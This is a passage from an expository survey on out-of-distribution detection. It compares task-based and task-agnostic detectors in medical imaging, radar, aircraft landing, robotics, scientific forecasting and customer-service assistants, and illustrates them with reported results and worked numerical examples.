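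The two scanner tests show that detectors can catch a nearly harmless change and miss most cases of a harmful one. On MRI scans from other scanners, the segmentation network's Dice score (a measure of overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.92 to 0.89, yet three of the five detectors caught practically all of these scans. On CT scans from other scanners, the Dice score fell from 0.50 to 0.18, but every detector missed at least 73% of them. One likely reason is that CT uses a standard brightness scale and MRI does not, so a new MRI scanner changes the histogram more.

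Entropy failed in a different way on healthy brains, with an AUROC of 0.15. It averages the uncertainty over the area the network marks as tumour. If the network marks nothing on a healthy brain, the scan gets the lowest possible OOD score and counts as perfectly typical. Vasiliuk and colleagues question whether a detector should reject such scans, because marking nothing is the correct answer.

MOOD-1 did better on changes that resembled its training anomalies. Its FPR95 was 0.11 on CT scans with patches of artificial noise or blur, which are similar to those anomalies, but 0.73 on MRI scans with simulated patient movement. In the realistic tests, the scans with a different tumour came from the same model of scanner as the ID scans but from another data set, so the detectors may have detected a difference other than the disease.

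### Unfamiliar images that the classifier gets right

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a distance detector's flags predict mistakes. They trained 50 networks to recognise ten types of target in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. For each network, the detector measured how far an image's features were from those of the nearest training image, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of the noisy images. The table gives results for two of the networks.

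| Test images | A: flagged | A: correct | D: flagged | D: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.6% | 95.7% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 66.2% | 98.4% | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Real radar, similar angles | 30.2% | 69.0% | 32.1% | 87.2% |
| Real radar, much higher angle | 87.7% | 26.3% | 95.6% | 80.7% |

The detector also flagged every photograph of household objects and every image of pure noise, which is correct under both definitions. But it flagged most of the clean simulated images, which network A classified more accurately than the noisy ones. It flagged fewer of the real images taken from similar angles, although both networks made more mistakes on them. The clean images and the real images show the ten known targets, so flagging them is a false alarm under the task-based definition.

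Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is not a good substitute for measuring a classifier's accuracy. Across the 50 networks, the share of images accepted had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy on only one of the four radar sets, the real images from similar angles, and that correlation was weak ($r=0.36$). Within that set, the flags still helped identify which images were misclassified. Network A correctly classified 76% of the images that the detector accepted and 52% of those that it flagged. On the clean simulated images, it correctly classified 99% and 98%, so the flags there were almost no help in finding mistakes.

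## When is each kind of detector appropriate?

The right detector depends on what people will use its flags for. In the radar tests, the detector flagged most of the clean images, although the networks classified nearly all of them correctly. Those flags would be useless for catching mistakes, but they might help an engineer who wants to know when the inputs have changed.

### What decides the choice

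*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven ways the images a medical model receives can differ from its training images: the type of image, body area, view, image quality, acquisition protocol, target (such as a disease) and patient group. Hong and colleagues start from the view that a shift should count as OOD only if it affects something the user cares about. A hospital could use this list to decide which changes it wants flagged. Some entries, such as patient group, need thought. Hong and colleagues count a child's chest X-ray as OOD for a model trained on adults, although pneumonia is the same diagnosis in children and adults.

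Five conditions then do most to settle the choice:

| Condition | Favours a task-based detector | Favours a task-agnostic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Task and labels | a fixed list of well-defined classes | no classes, or a list that keeps changing |
| Likely outliers | the hospital can collect them, and they stay the same | unknown or changing |
| Harmless changes | common, and false alarms on them are expensive | rare, or nobody has checked that they are harmless |
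| Models to protect | one | several that take the same kind of input |
| After a flag | an expert takes over the task | somebody retakes the input or checks the equipment |

A task-based detector can also manage without outliers, but the classifier's scores alone often miss new classes that resemble the known ones.

Suppose the hospital considers a misdiagnosis ten times as bad as referring a film to a radiologist. It should then refer any group of films if the classifier misdiagnoses more than 10% of them. In the earlier test with 1,000 films, the classifier misdiagnosed 8% of known-class films from the usual scanner and 20% of those from the new one. The hospital should therefore refer the new scanner's films, and a task-agnostic detector is a simple way to find them. If retraining brought the 20% down to 8%, the detector would still flag these films, but too many of the flags would be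 false alarms to justify the referrals.

Several models can share a detector only if the same inputs should count as out-of-distribution for all of them. A rib fracture lies outside the classes of a pneumonia classifier but inside those of a fracture classifier, so one task-based detector can't serve both. Both could use a task-agnostic detector that rejects knee X-rays.

The choice of detector also depends on how a flag will be handled. A technician who can retake a blurred film or refile a knee film only needs to know that the input is unusual. A radiologist who takes over the diagnosis would prefer flags on films that the classifier can't diagnose. When an aircraft is a few seconds from the runway, there may be no time for anyone to look at the image, so a flag has to trigger a safe automatic response.

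### A filter for radiology

A task-agnostic filter is good for catching wrong body parts and wrong image types, because these are out-of-distribution under either definition. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, tested such a filter for chest X-rays, assuming that nobody knew in advance what the outliers would look like. They trained a network to separate healthy from abnormal films and averaged its features over the training films. Their filter measures the cosine similarity between a new film's features and this average, and flags the film if the similarity is more than three standard deviations from its usual value.

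| OOD images | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-rays | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Children's chest films | 85.4% | 14.9% |
| Chest films from a Spanish hospital | 85.2% | 17.4% |

If 10 of 1,000 images are of the wrong type, the filter catches about 10 and raises 9 false alarms. It catches about 9 and raises 148 false alarms if the 10 are films of children instead. The settings or the ordinary films presumably differed between the tests, because a fixed threshold has one false-alarm rate on a given set of ordinary films. The Spanish films are also a poor target for a task-based detector. They show the usual part of the body, and many presumably show familiar conditions, so most of that 85% would count as false alarms.

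In a second task, the researchers knew what the outliers would be. The ordinary images were CT slices taken across the body, and the outliers were slices taken along it. A network trained with labelled examples of both caught 98.5% of the outliers, with a false-alarm rate of 11.6%. An autoencoder trained without labels caught 1.4%. Wrong slice directions are unusually easy to specify in advance, because an engineer can produce them all by reslicing ordinary scans, and they won't change over time.

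The hospital may also want to know that its films are changing as a whole, even if no single film looks strange. For this, Zamzmi and colleagues use a cumulative sum. If $x_i$ is the average score on day $i$, $\mu$ its usual value and $k$ a small allowance, the sum for upward changes is

$$C_i=\max(0,\;C_{i-1}+x_i-\mu-k).$$

A typical choice is to set $k$ at half a standard deviation and raise an alarm when the sum passes four standard deviations. A steady rise of one standard deviation then adds half a standard deviation each day, so the alarm comes on day 9, even though no single day stands out. In a simulation with 100 images a day, the share of non-chest images rose from at most 1% to between 2% and 4%. The cumulative sum detected the change on the first day, while the daily averages mostly stayed within their three-standard-deviation limits. Zamzmi and colleagues point out that such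 an alarm doesn't identify the cause, which could be the patients, the site or the equipment, so an engineer has to investigate.

### Two stages with invented rates

A filter for wrong body parts will miss most new diseases, so the hospital might add a task-based detector after it and flag a film if either stage does. Suppose the two stages have these rates:

| Films | Filter flags | Task-based detector flags | At least one flags, if errors are independent |
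|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chest films | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Knee films | 99% | 70% | 99.7% |
| Films of a new disease | 10% | 60% | 64% |

An ordinary film gets through only if both stages accept it, so the false-alarm rate is $1-0.98\times0.95=0.069$. This is slightly below $2\%+5\%$ because both stages flag a few of the same films. The system misses $0.01\times0.30=0.3\%$ of knee films and $0.90\times0.40=36\%$ of films showing the new disease. The filter alone catches 99% of the knee films but only 10% of the films showing the new disease.

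With 9,800 ordinary films, 100 films of knees and 100 films of the new disease, the system would raise about 676 false alarms and 164 correct ones. Improving the filter alone wouldn't prevent most of the false alarms, because they come from the task-based detector, which is the only stage that catches many films of the disease.

Multiplying the rates is correct only if, among films of one type, an error by one stage makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. Two detectors that use the same network's features probably won't meet this condition. The individual rates alone leave a range of possible results:

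| Where the two stages make their errors | Ordinary films flagged | Knees missed | New disease missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On different films, as far as possible | 7% | 0% | 30% |
| Independently | 6.9% | 0.3% | 36% |
| On the same films, as far as possible | 5% | 1% | 40% |

If the errors fall on the same films, the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more outliers than it would if the errors were independent. For knees, the share missed could be more than three times as high.

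The two stages' errors can also be correlated because the films show a mix of diseases. Suppose the "new disease" is really two equally common diseases, A and B. The filter flags 20% of A films and no B films, while the task-based detector flags all A films and 20% of B films. Their average hit rates are still 10% and 60%. Even if their errors are independent within each disease, the system misses no A films and 80% of B films, or 40% overall. The hospital should therefore run both stages on the same test films and count the misses directly.

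The second stage also cannot remove the flags that a strict filter raises. If the filter flags 40% of pneumonia films from the new scanner and the task-based detector flags 5% of the rest, the system flags 43% in total. It would be better to include some of the new scanner's films in the filter's training data, or to send the filter's flags to a technician instead of a radiologist.

### Monitoring an aircraft landing

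A vision-based landing system finds the runway in camera images and works out the aircraft's position from it. Dario and colleagues use three monitors for the runway-finding step, and each watches for a different kind of problem:

- The operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft is where the designers intended the system to work. It uses position and attitude data from other sensors and fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees.
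- The training-distribution monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flags the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor, which looks for signs that the network has failed, checks whether the network's internal values for a detection fall inside boxes drawn around the values for correct detections.

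Training-distribution monitors are task-agnostic. Dario and colleagues exclude detectors that use the network's features or outputs from this category, because an anomaly in those features or outputs could come from either the input or the network. By that rule, most detectors in the OOD literature are model-scope monitors.

They run the monitors in series. The first two don't need the network's output, so they can reject an image before the network processes it. The table gives results as shares of all 2,212 simulated images.

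| Monitors | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions rejected | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Training distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 16.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 10.5% |

Together the monitors reject almost half of the wrong predictions, which sounds useful. But they reject 41% of all images, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 8.2% instead of 9.7%. Among the images they accept, the error rate is still 17.7%. The network was wrong on 22% of the images that the operating-domain monitor rejected and 21% of those that the training-distribution monitor rejected, hardly more than in the whole set. For the model-scope monitor, the figure was 38%. (Catching errors isn't the only purpose of the operating-domain monitor, since it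 also enforces limits that the designers chose in advance.)

The three monitors' errors were nearly independent. Together they rejected 48% of the wrong predictions and 39% of the correct ones, close to the 51% and 40% predicted by multiplying their individual rates.

The monitors' ranking changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With mild random noise, the network was wrong on 32% of images. The training-distribution monitor rejected all of those, but also almost every image the network got right. The model-scope monitor caught only about an eighth of the errors. Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rate because such degradation is rare in practice, but they still conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

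Fog, one of the degradations, shows how the categories depend on the available sensors. The stated operating domain requires clear daylight, so the first monitor should detect fog. But the data set had no weather information, so the other two monitors had to detect it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on machine learning in aviation. Its definition of the operating domain, as Dario and colleagues quote it, includes limits on environment, place and time of day. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, identify three monitoring targets in the guidance. These are the model's input (provision EXP-05), its output (EXP-06 and EXP-07) and its internal representation of the situation (HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05). The paper describes all of these provisions except HF-01 and HF-03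 as "anticipated". The three targets don't correspond one-to-one with Dario and colleagues' three monitors, two of which monitor the input. The targets specify where to monitor, but the designer still has to decide what counts as out of distribution.

The two papers also use the same terms differently. Valentin and colleagues use "OOD detection" for methods that monitor the output, for example by looking for disagreement among several networks, whereas Dario and colleagues use it only for methods that monitor the input. Valentin and colleagues call an image out-of-model-scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features its prediction should rely on, such as runway edges and markings.

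To check for these features, they break the network's internal values into 512 components and train a simple classifier on which components are active. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 using only about 34 of them. However, the out-of-scope test images were crops with all four runway corners outside the picture, and the classifier had trained on similar crops. The result therefore shows that the monitor can recognise when the runway is missing, but not that it can detect a bad prediction on an image that contains one.

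### Robots that can measure their own performance

A robot can often tell afterwards whether it succeeded, so its designers can base an alarm on performance instead of appearance. Farid and colleagues first train a control policy with a proven upper limit $B$ on its expected cost in environments like the training ones. The proof uses PAC-Bayes theory, which adds a safety margin to the average training cost. The limit holds with probability $1-\delta$. The robot then tries $n$ new environments and records its average cost $\hat{C}$, on a scale from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm if

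$$\hat{C}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}>B.$$

The square-root term allows for chance variation in a small number of trials. If the new environments are no harder than the old ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most $\delta+\delta'$.

In one experiment, a robot arm learned to pick up mugs. A failed grasp cost 1 and a successful one 0, and the proven limit was $B=0.1$ with $\delta=0.01$. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, $\delta'$ is 0.04, and the formula gives these conditions for an alarm:

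| Trials | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | no alarm possible |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 23 |

When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector flagged the bowls as out-of-distribution after four trials in simulation and three on the real arm. A similar test, which uses a lower limit on the cost, can classify the new environments as in-distribution, again with a limited chance of error. If neither test is conclusive, the detector returns "unknown".

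Farid and colleagues also compared their detector with maximum softmax probability and maximum logit on a simulated drone. All three responded similarly to changes that affected the drone's flight, but the two standard scores also flagged changes that didn't affect it.

This approach suits a robot that can fail a few times without serious harm, such as an arm that drops bowls. It is a bad choice for a drone if its first failure in a new building is a crash. It may also miss small changes. If the arm's true failure rate rises from 4% to 8%, the new environments are OOD by Farid and colleagues' definition, but the rate is still below the proven limit of 10%, so more trials won't produce a reliable alarm. A designer who needs a decision before the robot moves has to use a detector that analyzes the input, and accept some false alarms over harmless changes.

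### Scientific prediction without classes

A model that forecasts humidity or the flow of a fluid has no classes, so the task-based definition doesn't apply. A task-agnostic detector can still be used, but it may not help. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* used several sets of simulated fluid flows to test a detector that relies only on the likelihood of the input. The model made large errors on the set with the highest likelihoods, and overall the likelihood did not track the error.

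The method that the paper proposes also scores the prediction. It trains a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, then estimates the joint likelihood of a new input $x$ and the model's prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$\log p(x,\hat{y})=\log p(x)+\log p(\hat{y}\mid x).$$

The first term is low for an unusual input, and the second is low for a prediction that doesn't fit the input. The detector flags a case if their total is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a small sample of training cases (32 in one experiment). It doesn't need the correct answer for the new case.

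A case counted as a hit if the detector flagged it and the model's error was large. The AUROC was 0.992 on the most varied fluid data, 0.936 on simulated waves and 0.808 on brain scans. For a humidity model trained on South America, the detector flagged most cases from Australia and Oceania, where the forecasts were somewhat worse, and all cases from Africa and Asia, where they were poor. The link between likelihood and error is only approximate, because its derivation assumes that the model is accurate on average and that the likelihood estimate is good. If the forecasting model and the diffusion model have learned the same wrong pattern, a bad forecast could get a high likelihood.

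TASTE, a method that Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, introduce, asks whether an input is unusual in a direction that affects the prediction. It gives each input a residual

$$r(x)=\Delta f(x)+\nabla\log p(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)-D.$$

Here $f$ is the trained model and $p$ is the density of the training inputs. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ describes how the prediction responds to small changes in the input, $\nabla\log p(x)$ points towards more typical inputs, and the Laplacian $\Delta f(x)$ measures the model's curvature. By Stein's identity, the sum of the first two terms averages to zero over the training distribution. In practice, a second network estimates $\nabla\log p$, so the average may not be exactly zero, and the method subtracts the average $D$ measured on training data. It flags an input if $|r(x)|$ is above a threshold set on ordinary inputs.

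In one of Kozyra and Reinert's examples, the inputs are two independent standard normal variables and the model predicts $x_2-x_1$. Then $\nabla\log p(x)=-x$, the model's curvature is zero, and the residual is $r(x)=x_1-x_2$. A threshold of 2.77 flags 5% of ordinary inputs.

Suppose all the inputs shift by a distance of 10. If both variables rise equally, the prediction doesn't change, the residual still averages zero, and the detector still flags 5% of the inputs. If $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ falls by the same amount, the residual averages 14.1 and the detector flags nearly all the inputs. A density score can't distinguish these two shifts, because both put the inputs equally far from the centre.

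The second shift in the example triggers the detector even if the model has learned $x_2-x_1$ exactly and its predictions are right everywhere. This is a weakness of the detector: its residual depends on the model's sensitivity, which doesn't always lead to errors. In Kozyra and Reinert's experiment, though, the trained network made its largest errors on shifts in the sensitive direction.

They got a similar result with handwritten digits. Moving the digits sideways changed neither the classifier's accuracy nor the residual, while rotating them lowered the accuracy and raised the residual. On a broader set of tests with CIFAR-10, the method had the highest overall AUROC of the seven methods tested, but that was only 0.629. On the usual OOD data sets, such as house numbers, it reached 0.765, compared with 0.852 for the energy score. Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge that individual residuals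 can be noisy, since the identity holds only on average. Their main tests used a toy regression and images, so it is unclear how well the method would work on weather or fluid data.

### Assistants with and without a list of tasks

A task-based detector suits a customer-service assistant because the assistant usually has a fixed list of things it can do. In 2019, Larson and colleagues created a data set for this setting, now known as CLINC150. It contains 22,500 requests, each with one of 150 intents, such as checking a bank balance or booking a flight, and 1,200 requests labeled "out of scope". A detector that flagged unusual wording would wrongly turn away a customer who asked for a balance in slang with spelling mistakes. Fine-tuning should help here, because Chen and colleagues found that it makes new classes easier to detect and changes of style harder to detect.

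The condition on outliers is only partly met at first. The training data include 100 out-of-scope requests, the same number as for each intent, and these have to represent everything else that people might ask. Once the assistant is in use, the company can collect real examples from its logs. When the assistant gains a new service, the company also has to relabel requests for it as in scope. A false alarm does little harm if the assistant asks the customer to rephrase or transfers the conversation to a person.

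A general assistant has no fixed list of labels, so a request's correct label can't be missing from it. The task-agnostic definition isn't much more practical, because the model learned from a huge and varied collection of text, and it is hard to say what lies outside it. Unfamiliar requests can also be easy. The assistant might write a good sonnet about a particular tax form, even if it has never seen such a request, and then get an ordinary-looking calculation wrong.

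Splitting the problem into narrower ones is probably better. If the developer wants the assistant to refuse certain kinds of request, those kinds form a fixed set of labels, and an ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples can look for them. If the concern is wrong answers, the developer needs a way to check them. Programming tasks often come with tests, so each attempt can be scored. A method like Farid and colleagues' could then show, after enough attempts, whether the assistant does worse on a new company's code. Most essays and advice have no comparable test.

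The methods for scientific prediction are also hard to transfer to text. TASTE relies on small continuous changes to the input, but text consists of separate words or parts of words. A model can compute a joint likelihood of a question and its answer, but a common misconception stated fluently could easily score higher than a correct answer in unusual words.
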